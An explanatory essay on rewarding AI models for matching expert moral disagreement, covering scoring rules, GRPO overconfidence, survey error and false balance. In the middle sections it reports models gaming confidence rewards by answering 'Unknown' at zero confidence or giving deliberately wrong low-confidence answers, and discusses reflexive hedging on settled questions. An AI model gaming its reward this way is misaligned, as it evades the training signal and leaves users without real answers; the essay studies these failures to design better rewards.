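# False balance and reflexive hedging in AI models rewarded for matching moral disagreement

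## Moral questions without an answer key, and the idea of false balance

People now ask AI chatbots for moral advice, such as whether to pay for a brother's degree, whether to end a friendship, or whether it is wrong to eat meat. To train the language models behind these chatbots, companies have to decide what counts as a good answer. Moral questions, unlike arithmetic, have no agreed list of right answers, so one proposal is to reward a model when the confidence it states in a moral answer matches the share of experts who give that answer. Critics worry that the model might also learn to treat views as open options when nearly everyone has rejected them, or to avoid a plain answer where one is available.

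### How a reward shapes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each of many possible replies to a question and draws one. In the reinforcement learning stage of training, the model writes replies to a large set of questions, and a grader (a person, another model or a simple formula) scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This adjustment depends only on the scores, not on what they were meant to reward, so if graders happen to prefer cautious-sounding replies, such replies become more common even if nobody intended that.

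The simplest version needs an answer key. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each question has a known correct answer and the reward depends only on whether the model's reply matches it. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as an answer the model knows. To address this, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adds a second part to the reward that depends on how well that confidence matches whether the answer is correct. Confident errors lose reward, and so do correct answers given with little confidence, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

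Neither scheme works without an answer key. A key can list 391 for "What is 17 times 23?", but it has no entry for "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and no one knows a procedure for producing one that all sides would accept. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation, using the question of whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first. Suppose the answer depends on a weighted sum of financial return, employee welfare and long-term sustainability. The question does not supply the weights, so anyone who gives a single answer has brought them in from somewhere else. A conditional answer may therefore be accurate rather than evasive.

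But missing weights leave a moral question open only if different reasonable weights lead to different answers. The answer to "Was slavery wrong?" is yes for any weights on freedom, suffering, fairness and prosperity within the range that informed people accept today.

### The proposal

The usual substitute for an answer key is human judgment. Raters compare replies, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. The proposal responds to two problems with models trained this way.

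One failure is the dogmatic verdict, where a model settles on one answer to a question that divides people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. The study put each dilemma to ten models as many times as humans had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. Where people nearly all agreed, the models came close to the human share. Where people split about evenly, the share from OpenAI's GPT models was off by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models frequently settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Forum users are not moral experts, and the models are no longer current, but this is the pattern the proposal targets. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that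 human respondents often showed indecision in dilemmas about allocating scarce organs, while models rarely did.

The other problem is that a model can end up with the opinions of one group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models lean left politically after this kind of further training. A company that hires its raters from one group may pass that group's morals on to everyone who uses the product.

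The proposed remedy, disagreement-matched confidence, rewards a model for stating a confidence in each answer equal to the share of a panel of informed people, such as moral philosophers, who give that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 panelists say eating meat is wrong and 40 say it is not. The model scores best by putting 60% on "wrong" and earns less reward for a flat verdict at 99%. If 99 of the 100 say slavery was wrong, the model scores best at 99%. In theory, then, the proposal rewards near-certainty on the questions where critics expect it to produce hedging. The critics worry about what happens between the reward formula and the model's finished answer.

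Jo built something close to a working example by training a small model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, to reproduce the share of Americans who chose each option in 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions. The average gap between the model's shares and the public's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterward on questions the model had not seen (zero would be a perfect match), so even a small model can learn how people divide. But the same model became less certain and less accurate on a general-knowledge test in which every question has one right answer. Jo suspects this happened because the test and the survey share a multiple-choice format. A second model, trained on the spread of answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more certain and more accurate on that test, so training a model to match shares does not by itself cause the decline. Neither experiment used experts,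 and neither trained the model to put its confidence into words.

The proposal also has a conceptual problem that better data would not remove. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) separates moral uncertainty, where one person is torn between competing views, from disagreement between people. The proposal treats a measure of disagreement as the correct value for uncertainty, but the two can differ widely. If 100 panelists are each only 60% sure that eating meat is wrong, all 100 say "wrong" when asked for a verdict, and the target share is 100%. If instead 60 are certain it is wrong and 40 are certain it is not, the target share is 60%, although no panelist has any doubt.

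Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should think and act, sets the similar-sounding goal of "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" (metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true). But the constitution ties calibration to evidence and sound reasoning, even where these conflict with the views of official bodies. A model trained on target shares, by contrast, loses reward whenever it departs from the panel, even when the panel is wrong.

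### Settled and contested questions

A moral question is settled if almost all informed people who have thought about it agree on the answer, and contested if such people are still substantially divided. The running examples are "Was slavery wrong?" for a settled question and "Is it wrong to eat meat?" for a contested one. Agreement does not guarantee that the answer is true, and whether a question counts as settled or contested does not depend on how heated the subject is.

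A committed answer identifies the position the model finds better supported. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as a qualifier, a caveat or an added opposing view. False balance means presenting positions as closer in support or merit than they are.

| | "Was slavery wrong?" | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Committed answer | Yes. It treated people as property, and no benefit to anyone else could justify that. | I think so, for people who can eat well without it. The animals' suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal. |
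| Justified hedge | Yes. How much blame falls on a particular person who grew up with slavery is harder to say. | Thoughtful people divide on this. Much depends on how far an animal's life counts and how the animal lived. I lean towards yes, without much confidence. |
| Falsely balanced answer | Views differ. Critics point to the cruelty of slavery, while defenders point to its economic role and the customs of the time. | Views differ. Some think animal pain matters, while others see no difference between hurting a pig and breaking a chair. Both sides have a point. |

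The answer about meat would have been just as committed if it had taken the opposite position. The justified hedge about slavery applies only to a related question that is still open, not to the verdict that slavery was wrong.

The falsely balanced answer about meat shows that false balance can appear on contested questions too. Informed people disagree about eating meat, but almost all of them agree that hurting an animal for no reason is wrong. The view that it is no worse than breaking furniture is a fringe position, yet the sample answer presents it as one a reasonable person might well adopt.

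Reflexive hedging is hedging in response to the kind of question asked, whether or not the answer is in doubt. A model with this habit would hedge when asked whether slavery is wrong because the question sounds moral, and it would use much the same words as when asked whether eating meat is wrong.

### Where the term "false balance" comes from

The term "false balance" comes from criticism of journalism. Reporters have long treated balance as a professional duty, which the media scholar Robert Entman described as giving both sides of a significant dispute "roughly equal attention". Balance also helps reporters who lack the time or training to check a scientific claim, because they can quote someone who denies it and leave the reader to decide. If one side has nearly all the evidence, the article misinforms readers even when every quotation is accurate.

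The best-known measurement is by Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They searched four leading US newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times* and *Washington Post*) for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002, left out opinion pieces and letters, and found 3,543 news articles. They took every sixth article, for a sample of 636, and sorted those that discussed the cause of warming into four groups. In a trial run, they coded articles separately and agreed 93% of the time. They compared the coverage mainly with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-sponsored body that assesses climate research.

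Of the 340 articles that dealt with the cause of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35.29% mentioned both but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Only 5.88% presented the human contribution alone, and 6.18% stressed doubts about it. The coverage did not differ significantly from the scientific view in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 on. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptics who had become regular sources for the press.

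The 35.29% also matter for moral questions. An answer can mention a minority view without false balance if it makes clear how that view compares with the majority view.

The idea of false balance can be extended from facts to morals, with some care. An article that gave defenders of slavery half the space would misstate both what informed people think and how good the arguments are. This is a counterexample to the view of the journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, that equal weight is a proper check on bias in political and social matters and causes trouble only in science.

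The standard for judging balance does change with moral questions. For the cause of warming, there are measurements that do not depend on anyone's values, and a scientific body had already summarised them. For a moral question, the standard is either how much informed support a view has or how strong the arguments for it are. One can count support, but judging arguments means doing moral philosophy, and the judge may be wrong.

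Boykoff and Boykoff's second measure covered what to do about warming. They found that 78.20% of 367 articles gave roughly equal attention to courses of action from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that coverage of the science had a real problem but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. This is a good objection, because how much to sacrifice now for people later is partly a question of values and cannot be answered with climate data alone. The 52.65% figure is still solid evidence of false balance, but counting the 78.20% as bias treats a moral and political question as if scientists had settled it.

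### Two failures that can occur separately

False balance gives a fringe position too much room. A model can also fail by declining to commit, and neither failure requires the other.

An answer that opens with "Slavery was wrong" and then spends as many paragraphs on the defenders' arguments as on the critics' takes a position but still misrepresents the debate. An answer that says only "That is a deep question, and everyone has to reach their own conclusion" includes no fringe position, but it doesn't answer the question. A count of the space given to each side, like Boykoff and Boykoff's, would catch only the first problem, while a check for whether the reply contains a verdict would catch only the second.

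The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has separate rules for how much attention to give each view and when to commit to an answer. The model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Where there is no moral ambiguity, the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". For example, if asked "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", it should immediately say yes rather than call it a complex question with many differing perspectives. It should also say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, but on euthanasia it should give context and generally take no stance.

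Declining to commit is sometimes the intended behaviour. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude, by default, to keep its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion to itself. It also condemns deliberately vague or noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as "epistemic cowardice". The two instructions are compatible because a model can openly decline to give its view and then lay out the main arguments, rather than hide its refusal in what looks like an answer.

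Openly declining to give a view suits a contested question much better than a settled one. A model that withholds its view on eating meat leaves the reader with a fair picture, because the matter is in dispute. If it withholds its view on slavery, the reader may reasonably infer that this is in dispute too. In that case, the model has created a false balance without presenting any argument for slavery.

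## How a reward for matching disagreement works

To train a model towards disagreement-matched confidence, a company needs a panel, a set of moral questions and a formula that turns the gap between model and panel into a reward. Checking the formula on paper narrows down where false balance could come from.

### From the panel to the reward

Suppose a company asks 100 moral philosophers "Was slavery wrong?" and 98 say yes (this and the other panel numbers below are invented). The target share for "yes", p, is 0.98. The model gets the same question and states its confidence in "yes", q, as a number from 0 to 1. A grader, here a formula, compares q with the panel's answers and returns a reward. Over many rounds of training, the model's stated confidence moves towards whatever value gets the highest reward.

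A common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For a weather forecast, the outcome is whether it rained. No event will reveal whether slavery was wrong, so the procedure can instead draw one panelist at random and code that person's answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that states 0.98 scores 0.0004 if the panelist said yes and 0.9604 if the panelist said no. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

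The draw gives 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how the panel divides, so the model's answer can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating the panel's share, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A company could also skip the draw and score (q − p)² directly, which would give the model the same incentive without the randomness.

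Some formulas that look just as sensible would reward the model for misstating the split. One is the absolute difference between q and the drawn answer, without squaring. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. With a panel split 55 to 45, the model would do best by stating 100%. The absolute difference is safe only if the company compares q with the share itself instead of a drawn answer.

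Suppose the panel splits 55 to 45 on whether eating meat is wrong, and the model gives a moderate-sounding 0.60 on both questions.

| | Slavery, p = 0.98 | Eating meat, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score when q = p | 0.0196 | 0.2475 |
| Expected Brier score when q = 0.60 | 0.1640 | 0.2500 |
| Extra cost of stating 0.60 | 0.1444 | 0.0025 |

The avoidable loss of reward from stating 0.60 is almost 58 times as large on the settled question as on the contested one. On the contested question, the expected score is poor whatever the model states, because nobody can predict a single panelist's answer well, and stating 0.60 instead of 0.55 barely changes it. A model that answered every moral question with a cautious 0.60 would incur nearly all of its avoidable loss on questions where people agree.

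### The logarithmic score and a few stray answers

The main alternative is the logarithmic score. If the drawn panelist gives the answer the model rated, the model loses −ln q, and otherwise it loses −ln(1 − q). This is also a proper scoring rule, so the best q is again the panel's share. Stating 0.60 instead of the share raises the expected loss by 0.421 on the slavery question and by 0.005 on the meat question, much the same pattern as before.

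The Brier score and the logarithmic loss penalize confident misses differently. If the model states a 0.99 probability that the panelist agrees and the panelist disagrees, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier score is still below 1, but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2. At exactly 1, the logarithmic loss is infinite.

This matters when a panel's data contain slips. Suppose all 100 philosophers think slavery was wrong, but two misread the question and choose "no". The recorded share is 0.98, and both rules count a slip the same as real dissent, so the model does best by answering 0.98 instead of 1. If it stays at 0.999, its penalty rises by 0.0004 under the Brier score and by 0.041 under the logarithmic score, more than 100 times as much. The logarithmic score also penalizes overshooting the share by 0.019 about seven times as much as undershooting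 it by the same amount, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. Stray answers therefore give a very confident model a stronger incentive to lower its confidence under the logarithmic score. But the best answer is still 0.98, and a model that is 98% confident has no reason to present slavery as an open question.

Developers who use the logarithmic score usually cap it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a capped version to train a model to rate its answer from zero to ten after giving it.

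### What the formula rules out

When the target shares are accurate, this reward favours near-certainty on settled questions. If a model trained this way still treats the wrongness of slavery as an open question, the cause must be the data, the training mix, the wording of answers or the grader.

The share recorded in the data can be wrong by much more than a couple of slips would cause. The training mix also matters, because a model can only match shares on questions it can tell apart. Suppose training contains equal numbers of questions like slavery, with a share of 0.98, and questions like meat, with a share of 0.55, and the model treats them all simply as "moral questions". The best single number is then the average, 0.765, which is far too low for slavery and far too high for meat. The formula penalises this by about 0.046 per question compared with getting each one right, but the model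 may still not learn the difference.

Wording is a separate problem because the Brier score depends only on q. A reply that states 98% and then respectfully presents the views of slavery's defenders for three paragraphs gets the same score as one that states 98% and stops. If the company adds a grader for the prose, the reward will also reflect that grader's preferences, including any preference for caveats.

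### When the model picks the answer it rates

The result above assumes that q always refers to a fixed answer, such as "yes". A chatbot normally writes its own answer and then rates its confidence in that answer. If the reward covers only the confidence, the model can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving an answer that no panelist gave, such as "Unknown", and stating a confidence of 0. An honest "yes" on slavery at 0.98 has an average Brier score of 0.0196, and an honest verdict on meat averages 0.2475, so evasion improves the score on both questions, and improves it more on meat, the contested one.

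Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this on factual and mathematical questions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they rewarded a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, only for being right, it solved 95% of easy problems in one mathematics set. Its accuracy fell to almost zero when they rewarded it only for its confidence, using either the Brier or the logarithmic score. In some runs, the model eventually replied "Unknown" with confidence 0.

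*Beyond Binary Rewards* closes this loophole with a combined reward of one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. The paper proves that a model can't gain by giving an answer that is less likely to be correct. The same reasoning applies to a panel if "correct" means "matches a randomly drawn panelist". The expected reward is then p² − (q − p)², where p is now the share for whichever answer the model chose. "Unknown" gets 0, "yes" on slavery at 0.98 gets 0.96, and "wrong" on meat at 0.55 gets 0.30. This reward therefore favours committed answers even on contested questions, as long as the model's stated confidence reflects how narrow the majority is.

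On HotpotQA, a reading test that requires combining several documents, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with the correctness reward. On six tests the model had not trained on, the gap was 0.21 with this reward, 0.46 with the correctness reward, and 0.40 before any training. This is an improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average could still be badly wrong on moral questions unlike those the panel answered.

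The proof covers only scoring rules that limit the loss, which excludes the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues calculate that if a developer rewards a model with one point for correctness plus the full logarithmic score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. A panel split of 55 to 45 falls below that threshold and a split of 98 to 2 is far above it, so such a reward would teach a model to dodge contested questions but still answer settled ones.

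The experiments show a similar selective pattern. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the documents removed, this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones, so the relative loss was greater on the questions the model was less likely to get right. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic part to about a fifth restored normal accuracy.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends the idea by training a model to write several answers in one reply, ideally with a confidence for each. This format suits a divided panel because the model could assign 55% to "wrong" and 45% to "not wrong" instead of rating only one of them.

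### How the update can undo the formula

Even with a proper scoring rule, the step that adjusts the model can distort the result. A popular procedure called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) collects several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The division is meant to put easy and hard questions on a common scale.

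In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that the division makes a model overconfident when the reward depends on a random outcome, such as the answer of a randomly drawn panelist. Suppose 70% of a panel says yes and the model's replies cluster around that number. The replies' logarithmic rewards differ more when the drawn panelist says no than when the panelist says yes, so the division shrinks them more after a "no". The minority's answers therefore lose influence and the model becomes more confident, which increases the imbalance further.

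Their first test used a toy model that chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 20 categories with known rates. Under standard GRPO, it learned to choose 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. In a second test, they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a given gene would have a strong effect in cells, and its calibration error was 0.29. Leaving out the division reduced the calibration error to below 0.01 in the first test and about 0.04 in the second. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, extends the analysis to other proper scoring rules and to questions with more than two possible outcomes.

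On moral questions, this flaw would turn a 55 to 45 split into near-certainty. A badly chosen update can therefore produce the dogmatic verdicts the proposal was meant to correct, rather than the hedging critics fear. A company can avoid this by dropping the division, or by scoring q against the share itself so that the reward no longer depends on a draw.

### Training on real disagreement

Researchers were training models to predict how people divide over a moral question, instead of a single verdict, before today's chatbots existed. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other users. They trained models to predict the share of users who blamed the story's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or who wanted more information. Their best model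 had a logarithmic loss of 1.03, compared with 1.61 for spreading the probability evenly over the five verdicts and an estimated 0.74 for knowing exactly how the community divides.

Lourie and colleagues also noticed an ambiguity in their model's predictions that carries over to confidence scores trained to match disagreement. A prediction of 0.5 could be a confident forecast that half the users will choose a verdict, or it could reflect complete uncertainty about whether all or none of them will. They changed the model's last layer to give a probability for each possible share of users, which distinguishes the two cases. A single confidence score doesn't, so a user who reads "60%" can't tell whether the experts are split or the model has failed to recognise a settled question.

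Most training data don't record disagreement, because developers reduce each item to its majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects methods that adjust a trained model's confidence. In one artificial dataset, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items and agreed on the rest. Adjusting the model to majority labels appeared to improve it, because calibration error measured against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but error measured against the annotators' actual answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

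The remedy that Tao and colleagues propose can work with only one human answer per item. On photographs labelled by about 51 people each, adjusting a model's confidence to majority labels left an error of 4.29%, compared with 1.51% using the full spread of answers and 1.53% using a single randomly chosen answer per photograph. The derivation above predicts this, since a random answer gives the right incentive on average. On pairs of sentences where 100 people had judged whether one follows from the other, a single answer per pair cut one model's error from 10.55% to 2.82%. More flexible methods that still used majority labels did no better than the simple one. For a moral panel, this suggests that a company could learn a good deal by asking many questions and collecting a few answers to each, although Tao and colleagues changed only the final confidence numbers and did not train a model to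 write answers.

If a company has a model generate the panel's shares instead of asking people, it would be rash to trust those shares on ethical questions without checking them. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) provides limited evidence of the risk from a simpler task, labeling digits. People relabeled computer-generated images of ambiguous digits that came with computer-generated labels, and the most popular label changed for about a third of the images. Models that learned from the computer's labels failed to reflect human uncertainty.

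Survey data avoid that problem and allow training without a stated number. Jo trained a model to match the opinions of the US public by applying the logarithmic score to the probabilities it gave each answer option. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) compared a closely related measure with one that also accounts for the distance between options, for instance on a scale from "top priority" to "should not be done". The two gave similar matches, and the paper mostly used the first, which doesn't need ordered options.

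Jo's paper gives too little attention to one of its comparisons. Adjusting a single setting, which made all of the model's answers more or less spread out by the same factor, cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.17 without further training. Full training cut it to 0.13. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require learning which questions divide people. A model can score well on average for matching disagreement when it has mostly learned a general level of doubt, which on moral questions would amount to reflexive hedging.

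### A system that trains the label, the reasons and the confidence together

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, built the closest thing to the full proposal, though their tasks involved sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness rather than morals. They used 5,912 conversational replies, 2,594 comments and 9,649 online posts, each labelled by three to six people. For each text, the model outputs a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

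The training has two phases. In the first, the model imitates examples whose rationales OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the majority label and the annotators' split. Texts on which annotators agree count more towards learning the label, and divided texts count more towards learning the rationale. The second phase is reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. The first part is 1 minus the absolute gap between the model's confidence and the annotators' share. Using the absolute gap is safe here because the confidence is compared with the share, not with one person's answer. The second part comes from a judge model that compares the rationale with the reference.

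For Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters, the average gap on sarcasm was 0.42 before training, 0.22 after ordinary training on majority labels and 0.15 after the full method. On offensiveness, the corresponding gaps were 0.27, 0.20 and 0.16. The full method was also slightly more accurate than ordinary training on all three tasks, so learning to match disagreement didn't make the model worse at picking the majority label.

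The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. A simpler version, trained to imitate examples with rationales and confidence but without reinforcement learning, had already reached a gap of 0.16 on sarcasm and 0.17 on offensiveness. The improvement also transferred only partly to new tasks. After training on sentiment alone, the model's gap on sarcasm was 0.30, better than the untrained model's 0.42 but twice that of the model trained on sarcasm.

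The confidence part of this reward follows the logic derived above and favours certainty when annotators agree, but the rationale part still encourages the model to discuss disagreement. The model is instructed to do so for every text, preferably with words such as "although" or "however". The judge's rationale score combines a mark for justifying the label with a mark for identifying sources of disagreement. With the settings Lu and colleagues chose, the second mark makes up one seventh of that score even when every annotator gave the same label.

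A caveat makes sense for one of the paper's examples, a post asking why a mayor looks "like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau", which 60% of annotators found offensive. The untrained model labelled it normal with 95% confidence. The trained model labelled it offensive with 75% confidence and added that some readers might take it as black humour. The instructions also require a caveat for a post that every annotator found offensive. The judge compares rationales with a reference, so the model could still be rewarded for matching a reference that expresses little doubt. But a developer who copied this design for moral questions would be telling the model to add a caveat to "slavery was wrong" while rewarding it for confidence near 100%.

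### Why "distribution matching" means something else

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result on moral reasoning that might seem to count against the whole proposal. The paper compares training methods that maximize reward with FlowRL, a "distribution-matching" method designed to keep a variety of good replies. The comparison used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with expert-written lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A small judge model checked each reply against the list, and the reward depended on how many of the weighted points the reply met.

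Variety did not help, although the researchers had expected it to because moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers. On real-world dilemmas, DAPO, a reward-maximising method, raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.37 to 0.67, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60. On dilemmas that call for reasoning within a given ethical theory, DAPO reached 0.76 and FlowRL 0.65. DAPO also scored higher than FlowRL with a Llama model. FlowRL beat two older reward-maximising methods throughout, so the results are stronger evidence for DAPO than for reward maximisation in general.

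None of this tests disagreement-matched confidence, because FlowRL matches a distribution of rewards over replies, not a distribution of opinions. It makes replies with higher rewards more probable, according to a fixed formula. Suppose one reply argues that eating meat is wrong, another argues that it is fine, and both meet the experts' list equally well. FlowRL is designed to produce them equally often whether the panel splits 50 to 50 or 90 to 10, because the calculation doesn't include anyone's opinion on meat.

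The study by Zhang and colleagues gives a few examples of the prose that a list of desirable points can reward. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for praising a poor-quality dress. The study shows six replies from models trained with three methods. All six recommend writing a truthful review and talking to the brand privately, but only after listing the pros and cons of both misleading readers and being honest with them.

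## How opinion data can make a rejected view look open

A model rewarded for matching a target share of agreement will match it even when the share is wrong. If a company's data put agreement that slavery was wrong at 75%, the model's doubt will look like good calibration. When nearly everyone agrees, most errors in opinion data overstate support for the rejected view, because agreement can't go above 100%. Polarization Research Lab's *Article Summary* describes the same problem in surveys of rare opinions, where most measurement error inflates the estimate instead of only making it less precise.

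### Careless and joking answers

Some people click through surveys without reading them, and others answer for a laugh. Suppose a fraction e of respondents pick at random among k options and everyone else answers sincerely. If t is the share of sincere respondents who give an answer, the survey records a share of

o = (1 − e)t + e/k.

With 6% careless respondents and two options, a unanimous panel shows 0.94 + 0.03 = 97%. A panel split 55 to 45 shows 54.7%. Careless answers hardly affect the contested question, but they give the settled one a dissenting 3% that doesn't exist. Solving for t gives the correction

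t = (o − e/k)/(1 − e),

which turns 97% back into (0.97 − 0.03)/0.94 = 100%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of e, the share of careless respondents. Pew Research Center (2020), a US polling organisation, estimated that bogus respondents made up about 4% to 7% of widely used opt-in polls, where people sign up instead of being drawn at random. The rate can be much higher in some groups. Pew Research Center (2024) describes a 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is close to zero, so e in that group was about 24% if half of the careless respondents said yes, and 12% if all of them did.

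The assumption that careless respondents guess evenly is also doubtful, because Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers. Suppose 6% of a panel say yes to everything and the rest condemn slavery. Asked "Was slavery wrong?", 100% appear to condemn it, and the correction returns an impossible 103%. Asked "Was slavery acceptable?", only 94% condemn it, and the correction returns 97%. A company can fix this by putting each wording to a random half of the panel. The two uncorrected results average 97%, which the formula corrects to 100%. This works however strongly careless respondents lean towards yes, because the lean raises one result as much as it lowers the other.

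The error can be large. A December 2023 poll reported that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center repeated the question word for word in a survey of 5,140 adults from a panel that it recruits by mail from randomly sampled addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. For careless answers to explain the whole gap, they would have to make up about 36% of the first poll's under-30 sample if half of them were "agree", or 18% if all were. Holocaust denial is more a factual error than a moral position, but a target share taken from a poll with the same flaw would also be wrong on a moral question.

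Even the 3% may be too high. Pew would not have chosen that wording, because confused respondents tend to agree with statements, "myth" is ambiguous, and a question this offensive can provoke answers that people don't mean.

The formula can't correct for sincere people who misread the question. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, blame inflated estimates partly on disengaged respondents and partly on questions about violence in general instead of specific acts. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI system interviewed respondents about their answers. Most "yes" answers came from misunderstandings, such as taking "force" to mean legal pressure or the military acting as police. A philosopher who is asked "Is slavery always wrong?" might similarly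 think of prison labour or an imaginary contract. The question "Was it wrong to enslave Africans in the Americas?" is less open to such readings.

Filtering out bogus respondents helps only a little. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), trap questions and an automated prescreening service each improved data quality somewhat, but matching respondents to voter records did not reduce error. Many bogus respondents are after the payment, so a company that wants expert opinion can avoid much of the problem by inviting people from a known list.

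### Small panels and smoothing

Expert panels are often small, and statisticians commonly "smooth" small samples by adding a made-up count to every option before calculating the shares. They do this partly to avoid the infinite losses possible under the logarithmic score.

Suppose ten experts all choose the same one of five options. Adding one to each option's count gives the unanimous answer a share of (10 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 73%. The other 27% goes to four views that nobody on the panel holds. With n unanimous experts and k options, the share is (n + 1)/(n + k), so with five options a company would need 395 unanimous experts to record 99%.

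Smoothing is based on the sensible idea that agreement among ten people is weak evidence of consensus. If one expert in ten dissented, a random panel of ten would still be unanimous about 35% of the time. But smoothing records the uncertainty from a small panel as support for particular views, and the reward then penalises the model for stating more than 73%.

Adding 0.1 to each option instead of 1 raises the recorded share to 96%. It is better to train on the raw answers with the Brier score, which stays finite even when a probability is zero. Small panels then give noisy targets, but the noise differs in direction from question to question and largely averages out. This is why Tao and colleagues could get good results from a single randomly chosen answer per item. The error from smoothing doesn't average out, because it moves the share away from agreement on every settled question.

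### What the answer menu offers

Careless answers and smoothing both spread support across the options a survey lists, so the choice of options affects the result. Suppose the ten experts can call slavery "wrong" or "acceptable", and all choose "wrong". With one added to each option, "wrong" gets 11/12, or 92%. If someone then splits "acceptable" into four versions (where the law allows it, where owners are kind, as a punishment, and where the economy depends on it), "wrong" falls to 73%, although no expert has changed their mind. A company can prevent this by letting panelists write in their own answers first, listing only the options that some of them chose, and adding any smoothing once per position instead of once per variant.

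The answer options also have to provide for people who don't take a side. The 2020 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, included the responses "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter". When it asked which groups have some conscious members, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 95.15% accepted or leaned towards including adult humans, and 0.18%, or two people out of 1,092, rejected or leaned against it. If the target share counts everyone who did not accept as a dissenter, it is 95%, but among those who took a side it is 99.8%. The question isn't a moral one, but it is the closest the survey comes to a settled question, and nearly all of the apparent doubt comes from counting people who gave no verdict as dissenters.

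Partial credit can also make a panel look more divided than it is. In an alternative scoring on the survey's website, PhilPapers counts a respondent as 100 for accepting an answer, 75 for leaning towards it, 50 for a neutral response, 25 for leaning towards another option and 0 for rejecting the answer. A panel whose members all lean towards an answer scores 75, the same as a panel where three quarters accept it and one quarter reject it. Pavlovic and colleagues faced a similar choice in their digit study, where people could mark each digit "yes", "no" or "unsure". Someone who answered "yes" to 3 and "unsure" to 8 counted as split 50 to 50 under one scheme and 67 to 33 under another. For a moral panel, it is safer to record the shares for, against and undecided separately, without adjusting them for strength of conviction.

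### What philosophers say, and what nobody asks them

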